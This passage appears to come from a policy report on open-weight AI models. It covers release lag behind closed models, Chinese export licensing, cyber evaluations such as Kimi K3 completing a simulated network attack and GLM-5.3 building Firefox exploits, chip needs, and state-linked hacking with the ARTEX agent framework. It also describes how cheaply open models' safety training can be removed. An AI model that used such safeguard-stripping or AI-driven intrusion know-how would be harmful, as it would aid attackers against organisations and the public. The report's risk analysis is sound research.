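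The licence requirement may have very little effect on open releases, because they would be approved automatically. An opinion article in Global Times (2026), published after the consultation closed, repeated the promise of "immediate approval upon filing" and said that most AI technology could still leave China freely. If the ministry keeps that promise, the rule will delay publication by only days. Lawyers are more cautious. Akin notes that the government has not released all the details of these easier procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force.

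For other states, the difference between a real licence and an automatic one could be large. In the invented example used earlier, a recipient state's mean wait for a new capability stays at 1.05 years if every open release gets its automatic licence. If Beijing refused all of them, the wait would rise to 2.2 years. Under an intermediate policy, such as approving releases only after a review of several months, the wait would be somewhere between the two. The rule matters chiefly because it would give the ministry a procedure it could tighten later.

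The prohibited entries could constrain companies much sooner. The easier procedures apply to restricted technology, so a model that met the definition of prohibited malicious-code technology could not get an automatic licence. That would give a company a strong reason to remove such abilities before release. The reductions by Tencent and Moonshot fit this explanation, but they also fit others. American companies have restricted their most capable cyber models for months, and a Chinese company might not want to be associated with the next large attack, whatever the catalogue prohibits.

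All this depends on Beijing's priorities, which differ from those of the countries that worry about recipient states. The ministry worries that others might use malicious code against critical infrastructure and government systems, or pass it to terrorists and criminals. It has shown no comparable concern about foreign armies using general-purpose Chinese models for planning or intelligence analysis. The draft also does not make open release conditional on any promise from the governments that benefit.

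### The case for open release and the case against

Supporters of open release point first to its benefits for people outside the large companies. Researchers can examine the model, small firms can adapt it, and defenders can use it without being blocked by a provider's refusals, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with strong growth in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They admit that studies of the economic value of open-weight models are scarce. The estimates they quote, such as a 2.2 per cent long-run contribution to GDP, concern open-source software in general and are weak evidence for AI.

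A more political argument for publication is that it wins influence. The NTIA chapter argues that if good American models are free, other countries have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's, and the United States gains a bigger role in setting international norms. South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland were supporting open models at the time. But this influence is limited, because a state that dislikes the publisher's policies can keep using the weights it has downloaded, whereas the developer of a hosted service can threaten to cut off access.

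The main argument against publishing weights is that it cannot be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can disable it the same day, but a developer that publishes weights has to find it before release, with tests that may miss it. Özcan and colleagues warn against being reassured by the lack of catastrophic misuse so far, because nobody tracks misuse systematically and the first clear evidence may come from a model that is already widely distributed.

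In its chapter, the NTIA also worried that open weights undercut chip controls. A hostile state that downloads a model saves the cost of training one and can use its limited chips to adapt and run it. The agency listed target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms among the possible military uses. It conceded that nobody knew how much open models add to what such countries could do without them.

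When the agency wrote that, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so restraint by American developers could have held other states back. Chinese companies provide nearly all current open-weight models, so the same restraint would now achieve far less and would give up much of the influence the agency hoped for. This strengthens the case for American publication, except where an American company would be publishing a capability that no open model has yet, because the company's decision still determines how long other states wait for it.

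MacCarthy argues for a middle course, in which governments test every powerful model before release and ban the dangerous ones, open or closed. Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. He answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by distilling or retraining it. He is right that neither kind of safeguard is secure, but getting around a closed model's takes far more effort. Distilling Claude took Alibaba thousands of accounts and over a hundred million exchanges, while one person can sometimes remove an open model's refusals in a few minutes.

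Other critics say that a ban could not be enforced once copies exist. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He says a ban would leave the models available only in the places where people now buy stolen credit cards, and most companies would stay away. This argument is reasonable for companies and casual criminals, but it fails for a government, whose intelligence service needs only one copy and can run it in a state data centre. MacCarthy says that the real enforcement problem is facilities outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with it. He would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, so that Washington has something to bargain with.

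Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, so a company could share a riskier model with selected researchers but not with everyone. They found no agreed standard for judging this in any country they examined. The closest equivalent in a recipient jurisdiction is the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. It asks developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release, and emphasises these measures for open-weight models because monitoring them after release is so difficult. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, had reportedly agreed to follow the code. Özcan and colleagues could not tell at the time whether open-weight developers outside Europe would do the same.

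## What published models can do and how far they trail the best

The *release lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and first appearing in an open-weight model. How long a state waits for an open-weight model as good as a withheld one depends on this lag. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its test scores when it came out in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on those tests.

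Estimates for 2026 put published models about three to ten months behind the best. Much of the variation comes from differences in method. The length of the lag matters because defenders can do far more in ten months than in three.

### How researchers measure the lag

The o1-preview comparison comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests) by the people who run one of them, WeirdML. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

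The likely reason is that developers train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and companies that publish open models do it more. But the lag measured on private questions may be too long. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies may run the models badly. The developers of closed models have also had access to some of the supposedly private questions.

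Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, compared with three in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to October 2025.

The lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring, so a model that is probably worse can still count. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

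Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the two could count as level under the more lenient rule.

Epoch AI also found that the best closed model was on average 8 points ahead. It compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a generous estimate for open models, and Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap. One reason is that companies do not always release their most capable closed models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

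The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have made their own measurements. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience. It also tested them on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly, on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of its benchmarks used questions that developers had not been able to train on.

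The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own published estimate for V4. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber tests.

| Open-weight model | Measured by | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | Overall capability | 3 to 6 months |
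| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 32-step network attack | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

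The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone differ by a factor of more than two. Open models do worse on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats its results on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges for testing them than it has short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

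It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and the lag on its tests has since shortened. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be right if open models are catching up faster in cyber skills than in other fields, but the disagreement could also come from the different tests. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for 2026.

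All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know when an open model will match it, which nobody can measure in advance. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the first completed attack

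Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. The final stage is running the attacker's own code on the target, which amounts to taking it over. The most capable closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any, so its score came entirely from earlier stages.

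The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack in the table above, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

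UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the public versions would help an attacker less. The simulated network had a planned route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards.

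In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users 100 days after that announcement and planned to publish the weights 111 days after it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published them after the test. On this measure, the lag was about three and a half months, shorter than almost every estimate in the table.

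That figure measures how soon an open model succeeded once, which even an unreliable model can do. A model that succeeds on average in one attempt out of 20 has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. By July, no open model had matched the closed models' reliability, so the lag was longer than three and a half months for an attacker who needs dependable results. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures may not care about the gap in reliability, since each failure in AISI's range tests cost less than $100 at list prices.

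A published model soon scored above zero on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference well within chance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. These success rates are not comparable with the 20 out of 41 in the government test, which used the strongest closed models of July and may have counted attempts differently.

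Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but Epoch AI's experiments, described below, independently support the claim that the model can build working attacks. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 is less impressive on cyber tests in general than on ExploitBench.

### A constant lag and a rising level

A government cannot judge from the lag how dangerous open models are. If the lag stays at six months, all the abilities that closed models gain, including the dangerous ones, reach open models six months later. A shorter or longer lag changes only when those abilities arrive. The published models of mid-2026 may already be good enough for a state that wants to break into small, poorly defended networks.

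The lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When closed models improve quickly, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability.

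The closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates a fictional research company with much stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planned route in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for each success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

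The test does not show that these models could reliably break into a well-defended organisation. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and no security staff watched the network. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months still holds, an open-weight model will be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. The new chip rule and Moonshot's and Tencent's reductions in cyber functions could delay this, though people can keep improving the models already published.

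Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

### Biological risk

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, and there are no published lag figures for biology comparable to those for cyber skills. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro included natural sciences, but a good score on science questions does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

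In 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran one of the more careful public tests of an open model. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, to find out what a hostile user could make it do. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI concluded the retrained model was not "substantially" more dangerous than other models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

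They criticise OpenAI's standard as a moving target because it tests whether each release adds much to the risk, not whether the total risk has become unacceptable. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already published, every release passes, but after ten releases the world may have a model that would have failed by a wide margin if a company had published it first.

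Other evidence is suggestive at best. The International AI Safety Report, a UK-led review of the research, warned that future open-weight models would probably help moderately skilled people with biological experiments, but this is a forecast. Neither the CivAI poliovirus demonstration nor Anthropic's distillation experiments settle the question for the models that recipient states can download.

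The most useful missing evidence would be a laboratory trial in which one group works with a current open-weight model, another works without it, and neutral observers judge the results. No public trial appears to have done this with an open-weight model released in 2026. Even a good trial with beginners would only show whether the model lets a private group do something it could not do before. Governments have trained scientists, so they need to know whether the model saves those scientists time or gets them past a particular difficulty, and secret weapons programmes will not publish what they find.

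If biology followed the same pattern as other fields, the abilities that Anthropic now offers only to vetted laboratories would reach open models in less than a year. That is a guess by analogy, and the lag in biology could be longer because the relevant data are scarcer than software data and some developers may leave them out of training.

### What the interval is worth to defenders

If every capability eventually becomes public, source controls can only delay this, and their value depends on what people do in the meantime. Because an attack needs both a capable attacker and a weakness, defenders who remove the weakness before the capability spreads will suffer less when it does. On this *adaptation* argument, the release lag is time to prepare, and AISI also describes it this way.

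Özcan and colleagues want specialists in the fields at greatest risk to lead the preparation. Operators of power grids and nuclear plants would strengthen their cyber defences. Companies that make DNA to order would check orders more thoroughly, so that someone with good instructions would still struggle to get the material. Specialist bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already review new technologies, and Özcan and colleagues want more of them to exchange information with AI safety institutes. They propose this preparation in addition to limits on publication.

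Some of these measures depend more on the recipient government than others. When a software company repairs a flaw, it does so for customers everywhere. But a buyer who fails DNA screening in one country can order from a company in another that does not screen, so screening works only as well as the least careful supplier that will ship to the buyer.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the announcement's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

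According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. They suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds ordinary flaws faster than organisations can fix them. As in Commey's calculation, early access helps defenders only if they clear this backlog before attackers get a similar model.

The head start was fairly short. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" within about three and a half months, and GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within four to five. Landolt and colleagues calculated that defenders would need 168 days to offset the attackers' gains. Counting from 7 April, that period would have ended on 22 September, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. At the industry average of 63 days, defenders could still have repaired most flaws they knew about in time, but not those found late in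 the period or in software that nobody maintains.

Open-source software projects often publish security fixes before the updated program reaches users, and attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether an open model could exploit this delay. They gave GLM-5.3 public information about recent versions of the Firefox browser and the fixes that its developer, Mozilla, had already published. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

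A Russian news report on the study, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attacks worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours each. Each attack used a flaw that Mozilla had not publicly disclosed. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in a new version on 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome after attempts that cost about $100,000, although a better model might succeed.

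The result suggests that a release lag of several months helps more with old flaws than with new ones. Defenders can use the interval to fix flaws that have been in their software for years. But developers also introduce new flaws every week, and once an open model can turn a published fix into an attack in two days, every later fix has to reach users before attackers exploit the flaw it reveals. The release lag doesn't help with that, so developers have to deliver updates faster or hide the change until they do.

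There seems to be no public study of how quickly the Glasswing partners fixed the flaws they found, or how quickly other organisations then installed the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to find and fix flaws within hours rather than days. The average of 63 days is far longer. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that none of the advice was new, so old equipment and a lack of money and staff seem to be bigger obstacles than ignorance.

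Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of serious harm. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden change. He also pointed out that after building a browser attack, the attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

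By 30 October, after many critical flaws in widely used software had become public that month, he said he was "nervous" about his earlier view, though he largely kept to it. He thinks the software industry will probably face an expensive period of repair rather than a disaster.

One weakness of his comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for more than four months. If little went wrong in September, that may be because the head start worked, in which case publishing the weights in April would have been worse. We cannot tell from the evidence whether this is right or whether, as he argues, the danger was always smaller than people feared. Attackers also need time to organise, and successful intruders often stay hidden, so a quiet month or two is weak evidence either way.

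The interval also helps some countries more than others. American companies choose who gets early access, and a government outside their programmes benefits only when the repairs reach its own systems. Some of the NCSC's other advice needs no AI model, such as disconnecting services that do not need the internet and taking offline old systems that nobody can update. A recipient government can order these steps for its own ministries and utilities without asking a source state, but it has to start before the next open model arrives.

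## What a state needs besides the weights

Anyone can download published weights for free, but a state can use them only if it has chips to run them, engineers to install and adapt them, data of its own, an organisation willing to use the results, and the money to pay for all of this. Together these make up its *adoption capacity*. Chip controls restrict only the first of these, so their effect on a state that already holds the weights depends mainly on how many chips its plans require.

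### Horowitz's theory of adoption

The idea of adoption capacity comes from the study of military history. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. A state without the money may look for an alternative, such as an ally that already has the technology. If the change is too great for the organisation, the state usually doesn't adopt the new way of fighting.

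The financial half of the theory fits published AI models badly. An aircraft carrier costs billions before it first sails, but a government can run a downloaded model for an afternoon and pay only for those few hours of computing.

The organisational half fits better. One of Horowitz's cases is suicide bombing, which costs very little but requires an armed group to change how it recruits and fights. Only some uses of AI require this kind of change. An intelligence service that uses a model to translate intercepted messages changes almost nothing about how it works. But if it lets software agents break into networks with few human decisions, it has to settle who is responsible and who checks the results.

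It is hard to predict which organisations will manage this. Horowitz measured the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, argued that size was a better measure. If scholars disagree on how to measure flexibility even in past cases, nobody should be confident in ranking today's intelligence services.

### How many chips it takes to hold a model

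A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory attached to the chips. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so storing the weights alone takes at least 18 chips.

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot stored some of the weights more precisely, and that size raises the minimum to 20. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory.

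Newer chips have more memory. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights took up two-thirds of the memory and a single text of a million tokens took another 5 per cent, so the server could hold about seven such texts at once. AMD checked that the model answered 1,319 maths questions properly but published no speeds. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users.

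Smaller models need far less. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which would fit on four H100s if stored at 4 bits each. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, from 2025, has about 117 billion parameters, which take up roughly 59 gigabytes and fit on one H100.

Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each could therefore hold K3. Together they have about 3 per cent of the computing power that a company from an embargoed country can rent in one foreign data centre without a licence under the November chip rule. Even so, NDTV reported that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had not recorded any hackers using K3 and believed it was too expensive for them. The hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, which cost less to run and have weaker safeguards.

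### The cost of 1.4 billion tokens

A recent break-in gives a realistic idea of the size of an AI-run operation. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the attackers' planning agents, which ran mainly on DeepSeek, read about 1.4 billion tokens, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

The price depends on how much of that text was new. An agent usually rereads its record of the job at every step, and a hosting company can cache the processed text and charge much less for reading it again. The table applies two price lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 1.4 billion tokens: DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, as of September 2026, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* from Doubleword, an independent company that hosts the published weights.

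| Host | All text new | 90% reread from cache | All reread from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $924 | $120 | $31 |
| DeepSeek, peak hours | $1,848 | $240 | $62 |
| Doubleword, real-time | $1,848 | $349 | $182 |

The middle column is probably closest to the real cost. CrowdStrike's figure leaves out the model's output, but every 10 million output tokens would add only $20 to $40. Doubleword charges the same for new text as DeepSeek does at peak hours, which suggests that DeepSeek is not selling far below cost. Even 200 operations of this size would cost between $24,000 and $370,000, a small sum for any government.

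### Uses that need one machine and uses that need thousands

The price list doesn't help a state that cannot rent, or will not because a foreign host would see its requests. Such a state has to supply its own chips. It can roughly estimate how many it needs from the rule that reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to compare chips. If it achieves a quarter of that in practice, 24 H100s would take about seven hours to read 1.4 billion new tokens with K3.

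DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters to read a token, a thirteenth of K3's number. The next table compares the two models.

| Use | H100s needed with Kimi K3 | H100s needed with V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Holding one copy of the model | 20 | 4 |
| 1,000 operations a day of 1.4 billion tokens, 90% from cache | 680 | 52 |
| The same with no caching | 6,800 | 520 |
| Agents for a million officials, each reading a million new tokens a day | 4,900 | 370 |

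These figures are too low because they leave out the extra chips needed at busy hours and the model's own writing, which takes more time per token. The true numbers could be several times higher, but the differences between the rows would remain.

A single machine is therefore enough to retrain a small model, or to serve a small hacking team, a propaganda office, or a weapons laboratory that wants technical help. A state needs hundreds or thousands of chips to attack on a large scale every day, to give agents to its whole civil service, or to search the conversations of an entire population. Training a new model comparable to DeepSeek's V3 in two months would take about 2,000 H800s. Guiding a drone instead requires a model small enough to run on a chip inside the drone.

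### Engineers, data and organisations

Some of the engineering is easy. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten chosen examples and less than $0.20 of computing. Building a system that does useful work is harder, because engineers have to spread a large model over many chips, connect it to other software and keep it running.

For cyber operations, however, this work is also starting to spread as free software. The intruders in CrowdStrike's case used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model a set of hacking tools and divides the job among several agents. It works with models from many companies. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026, but copies still circulate, along with a commercial edition. Governments can also hire help. NDTV describes a Chinese company of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four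 groups for $44,500 to $74,000. A state with few specialists could therefore buy or download much of what it lacks for hacking, though probably not for guiding weapons.

Private data is harder to obtain. Developers train public models mostly on public material, so a general model contains little information about a particular army's radar signals or drone footage. Russia has a lot of this data from its war in Ukraine. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg article, says that the data can improve Russia's military systems but does not make up for its shortage of chips. That is true of training a frontier model, but retraining a small one takes few chips, so the data may matter more for many military uses, and export licensing does not restrict it.

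Russia also shows why a single score for a country's adoption capacity would mislead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition for Russia's failure to turn good science into successful business. Research spending as a share of the economy has barely changed since 2010. But these weaknesses matter less to the security services. According to Charter97, the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, increasingly shapes AI policy, and Russia already uses AI for censorship, face recognition, propaganda and attack drones.

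The war has also drawn many specialists into the defence industry, leaving fewer for commercial AI and more for the uses that worry Russia's opponents.

### Computing power in Russia

Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*, an Italian news report, gives Russia's total data-centre capacity as about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. This total includes ordinary servers, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips Russia has.

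*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Russian target of one exaflop of computing power by 2030, or a billion billion operations a second. That would take only about 500 H100 chips if the operations are counted at 8-bit precision, but nearer 29,000 at the 64-bit precision normally used to rank supercomputers.

Import figures suggest that 500 is far too low. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) gives a supplier's estimate that thousands of AI servers reached Russia in 2024 through *parallel imports*, meaning goods imported without the manufacturer's consent. Two thousand servers with eight chips each would have brought in 16,000 chips that year, although some were probably weaker than H100s.

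A reasonable guess is that Russia has the equivalent of 5,000 to 30,000 H100s. Chinese companies can use nearly two million. Even 5,000 would hold 250 copies of Kimi K3, so Russia probably has enough chips for its intelligence services and army to use any published model.

But Russia is struggling to get more. The same supplier says that deliveries fell to tens of servers in 2026, and that buyers are looking to rent computing power in friendly countries. Old chips also fail. Without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown can mean replacing the whole machine, as Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) notes. A government working group has proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical infrastructure because Russia has none of its own, according to an October report by CNews.

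Electricity is also short, though for AI the shortage of chips is probably the tighter limit. The Moscow region expected to add only 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, a third of the plan. In October, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites with about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Still, 66 megawatts could power about 50,000 H100s, many more than Russia seems able to import.

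Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, also blames a lack of computing power. He told a conference in September that this alone put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones, and that Chinese companies faced practically no limits. His account is probably too simple, since American controls do limit Chinese companies and he was explaining his own company's position. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026) is more optimistic, putting Russia level with Singapore and Japan in the number of cloud clusters with AI chips. However, clusters can be small, so their number may not reflect a country's total computing power.

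Russian organisations are already using published models to make up for weaker domestic ones. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of tokens on its AI platform in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and gpt-oss 7.5 per cent. CSIS says that Russia also adapts Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models for government and military use. According to a December study by CNews Analytics, most Russian companies need only one or a few chips to run their models.

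### Iran, North Korea and Chinese suppliers

Only a loose upper limit is possible for the AI computing power of Iran and North Korea. In Epoch AI's customs data, all countries outside the United States and China together account for about 18 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022, and much of that is in large data centres in Europe, the Gulf and Asia. Neither Iran nor North Korea can legally buy American chips, so both probably have far fewer than Russia. But customs data could easily miss a few hundred smuggled chips, which would be enough to run several copies of K3.

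Smugglers have moved far larger quantities. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. A state that wanted only 20 or 30 would need a tiny share of that number.

China could also supply all three states with chips or computing power. Large chip exports would probably leave fewer for Chinese developers, who are already short of them. Renting out computing power is easier. China's proposed export rules would not cover models that run in China and serve foreigners over the internet, so an Iranian agency with no chips could use DeepSeek's service if it found a way to pay. A Chinese company would then see its requests, which a secret programme might not accept.

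### What chip controls still limit

Chip controls therefore mainly limit the scale at which a hostile state can use a published model and how easily it can train its own. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that most friendly states can control how they run models but cannot afford to train at the frontier, where costs multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year.

Models that need fewer chips weaken the limit on scale. In the estimates above, 1,000 large operations a day need 6,800 H100s with K3 but only 520 with V4.1-Flash. Russia could probably supply 520 without disrupting its other work. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If the number of chips needed fell by even a factor of 9 a year, a use that takes 6,800 today would take fewer than 100 after two years.

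The best open models are also growing, so a state that wants the newest abilities needs more chips with each generation. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, for example, is slightly larger than K3. A state with few chips must wait for a smaller model that can do the same work. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash about five months after V4 Pro and claims that the newer model gets better test results. Such a delay adds to the months by which open models already trail closed ones.

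## Recorded use of spread models by states and state-linked groups

The intrusion that used 1.4 billion tokens was part of a much larger campaign. In the 11 days from 17 October 2026, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

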